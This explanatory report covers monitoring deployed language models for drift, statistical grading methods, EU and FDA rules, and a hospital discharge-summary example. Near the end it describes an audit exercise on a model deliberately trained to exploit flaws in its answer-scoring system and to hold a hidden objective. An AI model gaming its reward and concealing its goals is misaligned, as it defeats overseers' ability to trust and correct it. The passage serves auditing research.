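The bank's monitors mostly evaluate one conversation at a time, but the bank also needs to know whether its assistant is getting worse from month to month. A drift statistic such as the population stability index is little help, because the inputs to a general-purpose model vary with the time of day and the date, so the statistic would show a change almost all the time.

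Anthropic (2026) measured how use of its Claude models varies over time in its June Economic Index report. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, a day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Such shifts can happen without the answers getting worse, so an operator has to measure performance directly.

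### Four causes of change

Performance can change because the provider alters the model or its servers. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains. One bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. After a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

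The deployer can also change performance by altering the prompt, settings or tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its programming agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Customers using the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

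The other two causes lie outside the system. Users may bring new tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months. The world may also change. If interest rates rise in February, an assistant that still quotes January's mortgage rate is wrong, even though its model, prompt and users are the same.

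### Rerunning a fixed test

The simplest method is to ask the model the same questions, with known answers, on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt, reran questions from 21 benchmarks on ChatGPT every month or every day. The best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

In their first test, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All 500 were, so always answering "yes" would have earned a perfect score, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported as evidence that models can deteriorate. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost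 always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. The model's default answer had changed, but neither version was good at the task. The March version often listed the divisors it should try and then gave an answer without trying them.

Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This looks more like a loss of ability, but that interpretation depends on which composites they used. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of primes, an overall score of 84% means it got about 70% of the composites right, little more than it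 could get by checking the last digit.

Much of the drop also came from a change in how the model followed instructions. The researchers prompted the model to think step by step, but the June version gave only an answer, and the average response fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When they asked both versions for a direct answer, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap about a quarter as large as with the original prompt.

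A change in a model's behavior can still break a product. For example, the June version of GPT-4 tended to add explanatory text around its code, so a program that ran the output directly would have failed even if the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such changes can also disrupt customers who have spent weeks finding prompts that work. A bank should therefore test the exact prompts and output formats it uses, vary the wording of some questions, and make sure a model can't score well by always giving the same answer.

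It should also save every answer, because the overall score can hide changes in opposite directions. On one arithmetic task in the study, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its answers changed. Saved answers also make the test more sensitive. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 800 of 1,000 questions right in May and 780 in June. If the two tests used different questions, chance could easily explain the difference. But if they used the same questions, and 30 answers went from right to wrong while 10 went from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

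A fixed test can still miss problems that users notice. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the bugs of 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also affected few requests at first. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests, it will typically affect about eight questions in a 1,000-question test. It may affect none if the provider keeps sending each customer to the same server, as Anthropic's system tended to do, and the tester's server is healthy. In 2026, the instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. The company later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

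The bank can narrow down the cause by running the test twice, once through the provider's bare API and once through its own complete product. If both scores fall, the provider has probably changed something. If only the product's score falls, the bank should look at its own prompt, settings and tools. If neither falls but real customers get worse answers, the likely causes are new tasks, a change in the world, or a fault that the test doesn't cover.

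### Detecting silent changes behind an API

Frequent testing can be expensive. DailyBench, a public project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper check that looks for any change in the model, without testing whether its answers are correct.

The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because they depend on the hardware and on what other requests the server is handling. The method therefore averages several replies from each period and measures how far the averages have moved. It then reshuffles the replies at random, as in the drift test on X-rays, to check whether chance could explain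 the difference.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models, some of which had received only a single step of fine-tuning. The method distinguished altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. Running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against $332 for the algebra test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

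Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed this requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, a model normally begins its reply to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, and tiny numerical fluctuations determine which one appears. Even a small change to the model can widen the gap enough that only one of them appears. To find such prompts, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token.

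The method needs more than one prompt because, if two tokens are equally likely, three replies to the same prompt will all begin with the same token a quarter of the time even when the model is unchanged. With five independent prompts, this would happen on all five only about once in 1,000 checks. With five prompts and three replies to each, hourly checks cost $2.20 a year and had an AUROC of 0.90. The best earlier method that used only output text reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

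Both studies found signs of change in real services. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The providers that replied to the researchers' questions would not share details. The second method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

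Customers who use a hosted open-weight model can also compare the service with a copy they run themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this, designed to use few queries and to avoid patterns that would let a dishonest provider recognise it.

None of these methods shows whether a change did harm, because a new graphics card and a worse model can both trigger an alarm. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. A bank could use a strict threshold and treat an alarm as a reason to rerun its fixed test immediately. These checks would not have detected the problems with Claude Code in 2026, because the API behind it had not changed.

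### Grading a random sample of real cases

To find out how the assistant performs on customers' real questions, the bank needs people to grade a random sample of conversations, including those that no monitor flagged. The required sample size depends on what the bank wants to establish.

If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 conversations, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

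Detecting a change takes more work, because chance affects both measurements. To have an 80% probability of detecting a change from failure rate p to failure rate q, using the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs n cases in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The table shows some results, assuming that each review takes two minutes.

| Change in failure rate | Graded cases in each period | Hours of review in each period |
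|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 780 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 77 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 127 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 | 38 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 | 270 |

A bank that reviews 200 conversations a month will notice a collapse in performance but not a rise in its model's error rate from 2% to 3%. It could pool several months of reviews to detect the smaller change, but it would find out later.

Reviewers also need to know the right answer. They can check the date of an early-repayment charge against the customer's records, but they can't check advice that depends on future interest rates. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report based on workshops and a literature review, lists missing ground truth among the main barriers to monitoring. When the outcome is unknown, reviewers can still judge whether the assistant used the right documents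 and mentioned the main risks, though this measures the quality of the advice and not its result.

The reviewers' standards may also change. If they become stricter, the failure rate will rise even if the assistant stays the same. The bank can check for this by mixing in some answers from the previous period, without telling the reviewers which ones, and comparing the new grades with the original ones.

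### Using a model as the grader

A language model can grade far more answers than people can, but its mistakes bias the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. It needs the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers that it passes) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers that it fails). If θ is the assistant's true accuracy, the share of answers that the grader passes is, on average:

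pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 84% of the assistant's answers when 90% are correct, which understates the assistant's accuracy. When only half are correct, the grader passes 60%, which overstates it. The formula recovers the true accuracy in both cases.

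Estimating the model grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also graded adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-graded answers are enough for a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. But the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the bank would need about 440 randomly chosen, human-graded answers to get an interval that narrow with the same grader. If it ignored the model grader and averaged those 440 human grades, the interval would be only about 6 points wide. Correcting a mediocre model grader's results can therefore give a less precise estimate than using the human grades alone.

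Another estimator, PPI++, avoids this by starting from the human grades and using the model only to adjust them:

θ = human-graded accuracy + λ × (pass rate on all cases − pass rate on the human-graded cases)

The operator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor model grader gets little weight. In the example, λ would be about 0.4. If the model graded a very large number of conversations, the estimate from 440 human grades would be about as precise as one from 580 human grades alone. This saving is useful but much smaller than one might expect from the low price of model grading.

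Tracking change over time is riskier, because the grader's error rates may depend on which model it is grading. Suppose the provider releases an update that makes the assistant less accurate but its wrong answers more persuasive. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, and the grader's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The pass rate stays at 84%. If the bank corrects it using the old estimates of sensitivity and specificity, it still gets an accuracy of 90%.

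*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which reusing estimates did more damage. A correction based on one set of human grades was applied to two models answering biology questions, and the result ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) separately for each model. A J of 0 means the grader is no better than guessing. One grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. The bank should therefore collect new human grades after every model update. It should also rerun the grader on old answers, since the grader may be a commercial model that can change without notice.

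### Subgroups, complaints and incidents

The bank should also track failure rates for separate groups of customers, but small groups supply few cases. If 5% of conversations are in Turkish, a random sample of 3,800 will contain about 190 of them. At a failure rate of 2%, reviewers would expect about four failures. If the rate doubled, they would expect about eight, and an increase that small is hard to distinguish reliably from chance. The bank can review extra Turkish conversations and give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate. It should also expect some false alarms when it compares many groups. With 20 independent groups tested at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent change even if no group's failure rate has changed.

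Complaints cover all conversations and cost little to collect, and users' reports led Anthropic to investigate in both 2025 and 2026. But the company had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation. The bank could have the same trouble. Suppose it has 20,000 conversations a week and one failure in 100 leads to a complaint. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, weekly complaints rise from an average of four to six, but even at a 2% failure rate, about one week in five has six or more.

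Complaints are also a biased sample. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. Customers who believe a wrong answer won't complain about it. Complaints are most useful for finding specific faults. The bank should record the time, model version and prompt version for each one, so that engineers can match a cluster of complaints to a recent change. It should investigate serious incidents, such as a missed repayment caused by a wrong date, even if they happen only once.

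### Summarising usage while protecting privacy

To find out whether customers have brought new tasks, the bank needs to know what they ask about, preferably without employees reading thousands of private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this purpose. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model then writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and finally a model removes any description that still contains private information.

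In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has also used it to find patterns that are invisible in single conversations, including a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam.

Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries when they audited 5,000 conversations, but their method has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether an attacker could extract private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Every method of this kind loses some detail. If the system discards groups with fewer than 50 conversations, for instance, the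 bank won't see a new use until at least 50 conversations involve it.

A usage summary can explain a change in the failure rate when combined with graded samples, which show whether the answers were right. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of ordinary mortgage questions and 10% of questions about loans for heat pumps. If the heat pump questions grow from 10% to 25% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises from 1.9% to about 3.3%, even though the assistant is no worse at either kind of question. The bank can check for this by applying the new failure rate for each topic to the old mix of topics. If the result is still 1.9%, the bank should improve the assistant's answers about heat pump loans instead of looking for a fault in the latest model update.

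### Keeping the fixed test useful

The same summary shows when the fixed test no longer represents what customers ask. A test written before the heat-pump loan existed will give a steady score however badly the assistant answers questions about that loan. The answer key can also go out of date. After a change in interest rates, the assistant would lose marks for giving the new rate because the key still lists the old one.

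Test questions can also leak into training data. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses. This helped Narayanan and Kapoor check the work, but it also means that a developer could train on them, even by accident. A model that has learned the answers will score well without being better at the task, and the higher score could hide a decline elsewhere. The bank should keep its questions off the web and check whether its contract allows the provider to train on what the bank sends. It can also change figures such as the loan size in some questions at each run and calculate the new answers automatically.

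The bank can replace perhaps a quarter of the questions at a time, because if it replaced them all at once, it could not tell whether a lower score came from a harder test or a worse assistant. It can run the old and new versions on the same day. If the assistant scores 92% on the old version and 88% on the new one, the four-point difference comes from the questions, and the bank can adjust for it when comparing later scores with earlier ones.

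## What regulators ask for now and what they can realistically expect

The bank in the earlier examples could choose its own references and tests, but a regulator has to write rules for thousands of operators, many of whom use a model that another company trained. Most operators could not follow a rule to compare inputs with the model's training data. Current laws and guidance mostly require evidence about performance instead, but they do not specify how accurate a monitor should be or what should happen after an alarm.

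### European rules

The European Union's AI Act places its main monitoring duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that put those systems on the market under their own names. High-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness. The bank's mortgage assistant would probably not count as high-risk while it only answers questions, but a version that decided who gets a loan would.

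The current text of *Article 72*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow providers to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. They also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

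Article 72 does not mention a training distribution, so a provider could base its monitoring plan on graded samples and incident reports. The classical assumption appears in Article 10, which requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank that trained a credit model on its own loan records can check this, but if it builds the system on a purchased language model, it can check only the data it added.

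Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is too coarse to serve as a reference set. Developers of the most capable models can also sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025), which commits them to gathering information about their models after release, for example from user feedback, and to reporting serious incidents. Neither the summary requirement nor the safety chapter involves comparing users' prompts with training data.

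Aviation regulators rely much more on the classical approach. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to define an operational design domain (ODD), show that their training data cover it, and monitor whether the system stays inside it. The maker of a runway detector can do all of this because it collected the images, although the data may still not match the written conditions, as in the runway study. A company that sold pilots an assistant based on a purchased language model could define and monitor the operating conditions but could not show what the training data covered.

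### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed most of its AI policy for devices with one narrow task. Its draft guidance from January 2025 warned that the performance of AI devices "may change or degrade over time" and said manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Later that year, the FDA asked for comments on how to detect drift in both inputs and outputs, according to *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The maker of an X-ray classifier can measure a change in inputs against its own training images, but a company that builds on someone else's language model needs another baseline.

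In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and creates no obligations. The agency left open whether acting on the paper's ideas would require new legal powers.

Under the approach in the paper, manufacturers would test the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards, not just the underlying model. They would begin with benchmarks before the product goes on sale. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas the benchmarks could cover, such as recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. Manufacturers would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example through shadow deployment, in which the product processes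 real cases without affecting patients' care.

*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes three possible components of monitoring after release. The references in the last column follow from what each component measures.

| Component | What the manufacturer does | Reference it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-benchmarking | Repeats the tests at intervals and compares the scores with thresholds set in advance | The original tests and thresholds |
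| Sampled review | Has clinicians judge a sample of real inputs and outputs | The clinicians' standard of good care |
| Degradation monitoring | Looks for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data environment or parts of the model | An earlier sample of inputs and outputs |

None of these requires the language model's training data. A manufacturer could use its pre-release results as a baseline and compare every later version with them. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Hall Render, explains that this comparison could apply to changes in prompts and search methods as well as in the model.

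The baseline still has to be good. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients, as Innolitics notes. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device regulation specialist, identifies a more basic gap, which is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Manufacturers normally derive a device's pass thresholds from such requirements, so without them a company could repeat its tests faithfully against arbitrary thresholds.

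### Trading tests before release for monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells services to device makers, argues strongly that the agency should. It reasons that a study before release measures one version of a product on one group of patients, whereas monitoring continues as both change.

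The drawback is that failures reach patients before monitoring detects them. Suppose a product gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 uses, and doctors and patients use it 10,000 times a month. Clinicians who review 200 random cases a month would have an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in any given month. On average, they would find the first after about five and a half months, and by then the product would have given about 55 dangerous answers. A larger sample or an automatic check on every answer would shorten the delay, so the trade is reasonable only if the manufacturer can say how quickly its monitoring would detect a given failure rate.

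Lenz also doubts that the FDA would make this trade. The agency has offered a similar one for other devices in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through. Existing quality rules would also need attention, because they require manufacturers to re-verify a released device when they change its design, and a generative product's performance may drift without a design change.

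Changes by the model's developer are especially difficult to handle. Manufacturers can already describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan, on which the FDA issued final guidance in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. But a manufacturer can hardly describe in advance an update that another company has not yet designed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA wants advice on using contracts and technical controls to detect and respond to such updates.

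The FDA also proposes voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, the origins of its training data, its known failures and its update commitments. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but without seeing it. This would help the FDA's reviewers, but device makers could not use the information to set a monitor's threshold. Innolitics quotes the FDA as recognising that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose".

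None of this is likely to become binding soon. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came years later. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is on the agency's list of priorities for fiscal year 2027.

### What practitioners told NIST

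NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, covers monitoring across all industries. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. The report lists problems that practitioners described, but it doesn't test any monitoring method, and the number of comments on a problem doesn't show how common the problem is.

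The researchers divide monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended
- **Operations:** whether the service runs consistently
- **Human factors:** whether people can understand the system and get good results from it
- **Security:** whether attackers can exploit or misuse it
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and standards
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects benefit people

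Most of the methods discussed so far belong to the functionality category, where Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the open challenges. Workshop participants seemed more worried about how to measure functionality well than about what to measure. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which the researchers think could mean the subject is underexplored. This matters for any system that relies on a person to catch its mistakes.

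Participants also described missing standards. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another said people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. A third asked how to track OOD behaviour using agent identifiers, which are labels that link an action to a particular AI agent, but did not specify a reference distribution. An identifier can show which agent deleted a file, but someone still has to decide which deletions are normal for that agent.

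Several participants wanted common tools, but these are hard to build because the right measurements differ so much between uses. A regulator setting one drift threshold for every product would have the same difficulty, and would do better to specify what evidence operators must produce and let them choose the measurements.

### Who should do the work

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association (AHA) had similarly asked the FDA for risk-based monitoring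 standards aimed at vendors and developers.

In comments on the FDA's 2025 request, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide for monitoring after release and that duplicate requirements could harm patients and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions of use instead of a product's general "competency". In effect, this would make the ODD the reference, which would suit a product that does one job but be harder to apply to one that accepts any medical question.

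Neither developers nor deployers can do the monitoring alone, because each has information the other lacks. A hospital that deploys a model can compare its answers with patient records, which the developer normally cannot see. But the hospital may not know when the developer changes the model. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers learn how customers use their models only if a deployer monitors that use or passes on what its own customers report. Privacy law and contracts can prevent deployers from sharing their logs, so a regulator that made developers wholly responsible would also have to give them a lawful way to learn about failures.

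### Six things a regulator can ask for

A regulator can require six kinds of evidence, none of which depends on access to the full training data. The table divides the work between the company that trained the model and the deployer, which here includes any vendor that builds a product on the model.

| Expectation | Model developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reference | Documents the uses it tested, the results and the known limits for each version | States which sample or conditions count as normal, why it chose them and what they leave out |
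| Measured detection and false-alarm rates | Publishes both rates for any monitor it supplies, by type of failure | Measures both again on its own cases |
| Sampled review with error bounds | Reviews cases from many customers where contracts and privacy law allow | Grades random cases, including ones that raised no alarm, and reports a range as well as a rate |
| Notice of model changes | Announces changes in advance and keeps the old version running for a fixed period | Reruns its tests before switching and records its own changes to prompts and tools |
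| Incident reports | Collects reports from all customers and warns those who may have the same fault | Reports serious failures with the time, the version and the output |
| A named response to each alarm | Provides a contact and a way to return to the earlier version | Names who must act, how soon, and what replaces the system in the meantime |

The regulator should require both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, and one that flags everything catches every failure. The company should measure both rates on a realistic mix of cases and report how many it used. If a monitor was tested on only ten failures and caught nine, its true detection rate could still be below 60%.

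Smaller deployers may not be able to grade enough cases alone. If 20 clinics use the same product and each grades 50 cases a month, the vendor can pool 1,000 cases and get a much better estimate of the average failure rate, but a serious problem at one clinic could be hard to see in the average. Suppose the failure rate is 1% at 19 clinics and 10% at the twentieth. The pooled rate is 1.45%, while the affected clinic should find about five failures in its own 50 cases. The vendor should therefore report results for each clinic as well as the total, even though the individual figures are less precise.

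Regulators can't realistically expect a monitor to flag every unfamiliar input, or expect a sample of a few hundred cases to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. For rare and severe failures, they have to rely on incident reports, limits on what the system may do without approval, and checks that run on every case.

### A hospital tool that drafts discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital that sends home 1,500 patients a month buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries from each patient's notes, test results and prescriptions. The summary informs the family doctor about the hospital stay and the medicines the patient should take. The vendor built the tool on another company's language model. A hospital doctor edits and signs every draft. A draft might omit that doctors stopped a blood thinner, list an old dose, or include a follow-up appointment that nobody made.

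The FDA may not regulate such a tool. Hall Render notes that some uses of AI for clinical documentation may fall outside the agency's authority over devices. Crowell & Moring advise makers of documentation tools that also generate clinical content to reassess whether that authority covers them. Covington points out that the discussion paper does not settle which functions count as devices. The hospital should therefore write its expectations into the purchase contract, where they apply whatever the FDA decides.

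A weak plan might be one sentence in which the vendor promises to monitor inputs continuously for drift from the model's training data and to investigate significant deviations. But the vendor doesn't have the training data, so it probably compares new records with some other sample, such as records from the first hospital that tried the tool. Another hospital using the tool can't tell whether its own patients resemble those in the sample. The alarm may go off every winter when flu patients arrive, but it won't go off if an update to the language model makes the tool omit stopped medicines, because the input records will look the same as before.

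An adequate plan would start with a month of shadow deployment, in which the tool drafts a summary for every patient but the doctors write their own without seeing the drafts. Clinicians then grade a random sample of the drafts against the patients' charts. These graded cases become the reference, and the plan lists what the sample lacks, such as children if the hospital has no children's ward yet.

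Once the tool is in use, software compares the medicines in each draft with the pharmacy's discharge record and flags any mismatch. To test this check, the vendor plants 200 medication errors in otherwise correct drafts. Suppose the check catches 180 of them, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%, and also flags 3% of correct drafts. If 2% of real drafts contain a medication error, the check will catch about 27 of the 30 errors each month and flag about 44 correct drafts, so nearly two in five of the 71 alarms will point to real errors. At five minutes per alarm, a pharmacist will need about six hours a month to review them.

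Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. To find out, clinicians also grade 150 random drafts a month before doctors edit them. Over three months, they might find nine medication errors in 450 drafts. If the software missed four of the nine, the hospital should doubt the 90% figure, because software that catches 90% of errors would miss four or more out of nine less than 1% of the time.

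The same sample measures the tool's error rate, but the hospital has to be careful about when to act on it. Suppose it suspends the tool whenever more than 2% of a month's 150 graded drafts contain a medication error. If the true rate is exactly 2%, chance alone will produce four or more errors, enough to trigger a suspension, in about one month out of three. Over three months, nine errors in 450 drafts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 3.8%. The hospital could instead suspend the medication section when the lower end of the three-month interval is above 2%, and grade more cases if the upper end is above 5%.

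Clinicians should also check the signed version of each sampled draft, because monitoring only the language model would miss changes in how well doctors correct its errors. Suppose doctors corrected eight of nine medication errors in the spring but only four of nine in the autumn. Five errors would have reached family doctors instead of one, although the tool was no worse. Numbers this small can't prove that the doctors have become less careful, but they are a good reason to look more closely.

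The table compares the two plans.

| Expectation | Weak plan | Adequate plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "The training data", which neither the vendor nor the hospital has | Graded drafts from the hospital's own patients, with a list of what the sample lacks |
| Detection and false alarms | No figures | The vendor measures both with planted errors; the hospital checks them against real errors |
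| Sampled review | Only after complaints | 150 random drafts a month, graded before and after the doctor's edits, with confidence intervals |
| Model changes | The vendor may update the tool at any time | 30 days' notice from the model's developer; the vendor reruns 300 stored cases before switching |
| Incidents | Staff can email the vendor | The hospital reports any harmful error within a day, and the vendor warns its other customers |
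| Response | The vendor "will investigate" | A pharmacist checks each flagged draft before a doctor signs it; a named physician can turn the tool off, and doctors then write the summaries themselves |

The 300 stored cases should include many patients whose medicines changed during their stay, because mistakes in those cases would do the most harm. The vendor should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every summary that got worse, even if the average improved. If the model's developer refuses to give notice, the vendor can run the inexpensive checks for silent changes described earlier, though these detect a change only after it has happened.

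Even the adequate plan would miss some failures. If the tool made a particular dangerous mistake once in 5,000 drafts, the mistake would occur about every three months, but the clinicians would see it in their sample only about once every three years. A doctor, a patient or the pharmacy would probably notice it first, so the hospital needs an easy way for them to report it.

### Training data still matter for audits

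Developers might welcome a list of expectations that does not require them to disclose their training data, but a sceptic could object that it rewards companies for withholding the data until regulators stopped asking. Regulators may still have reason to ask for the data for purposes other than monitoring. An auditor, for example, may need them to find out why a model behaves as it does or what its developers taught it, even if a hospital does not need them for its daily checks.

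Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which four teams of researchers tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data. All three found the objective, and they relied heavily on being able to look through some of the data. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data and failed, so the exercise can't show how much of the difference was due to the data alone. It also involved only one model, with an objective that someone had planted. Still, the successful teams could search the data for clues, whereas the other team had to work out from conversations what to ask about.

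Auditors could also use the data to answer more ordinary questions. If the hospital's vendor tested its tool on a public collection of medical notes, an auditor could check whether the model had been trained on the same notes, which would inflate the test results. An auditor could also check whether the safety training included any examples in Turkish, or whether a developer had trained on customers' records after promising not to.

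The FDA's proposed master files would cover a little of this, because they could describe where the training data came from. But a description of sources would not have been enough for the teams in Anthropic's exercise, who searched the data themselves. A regulator could require developers to let approved auditors search the data on the developer's own computers and receive the matching passages without copying the whole dataset. The search tools built for open models show that this is technically feasible even for trillions of words.

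Such searches would depend on the developer having kept all the training data. A developer could leave embarrassing material out of the index, or may have deleted the data from an early stage of training. A regulator that wants useful audits later therefore has to require developers now to keep the data from each training stage and a dated record of what they used.
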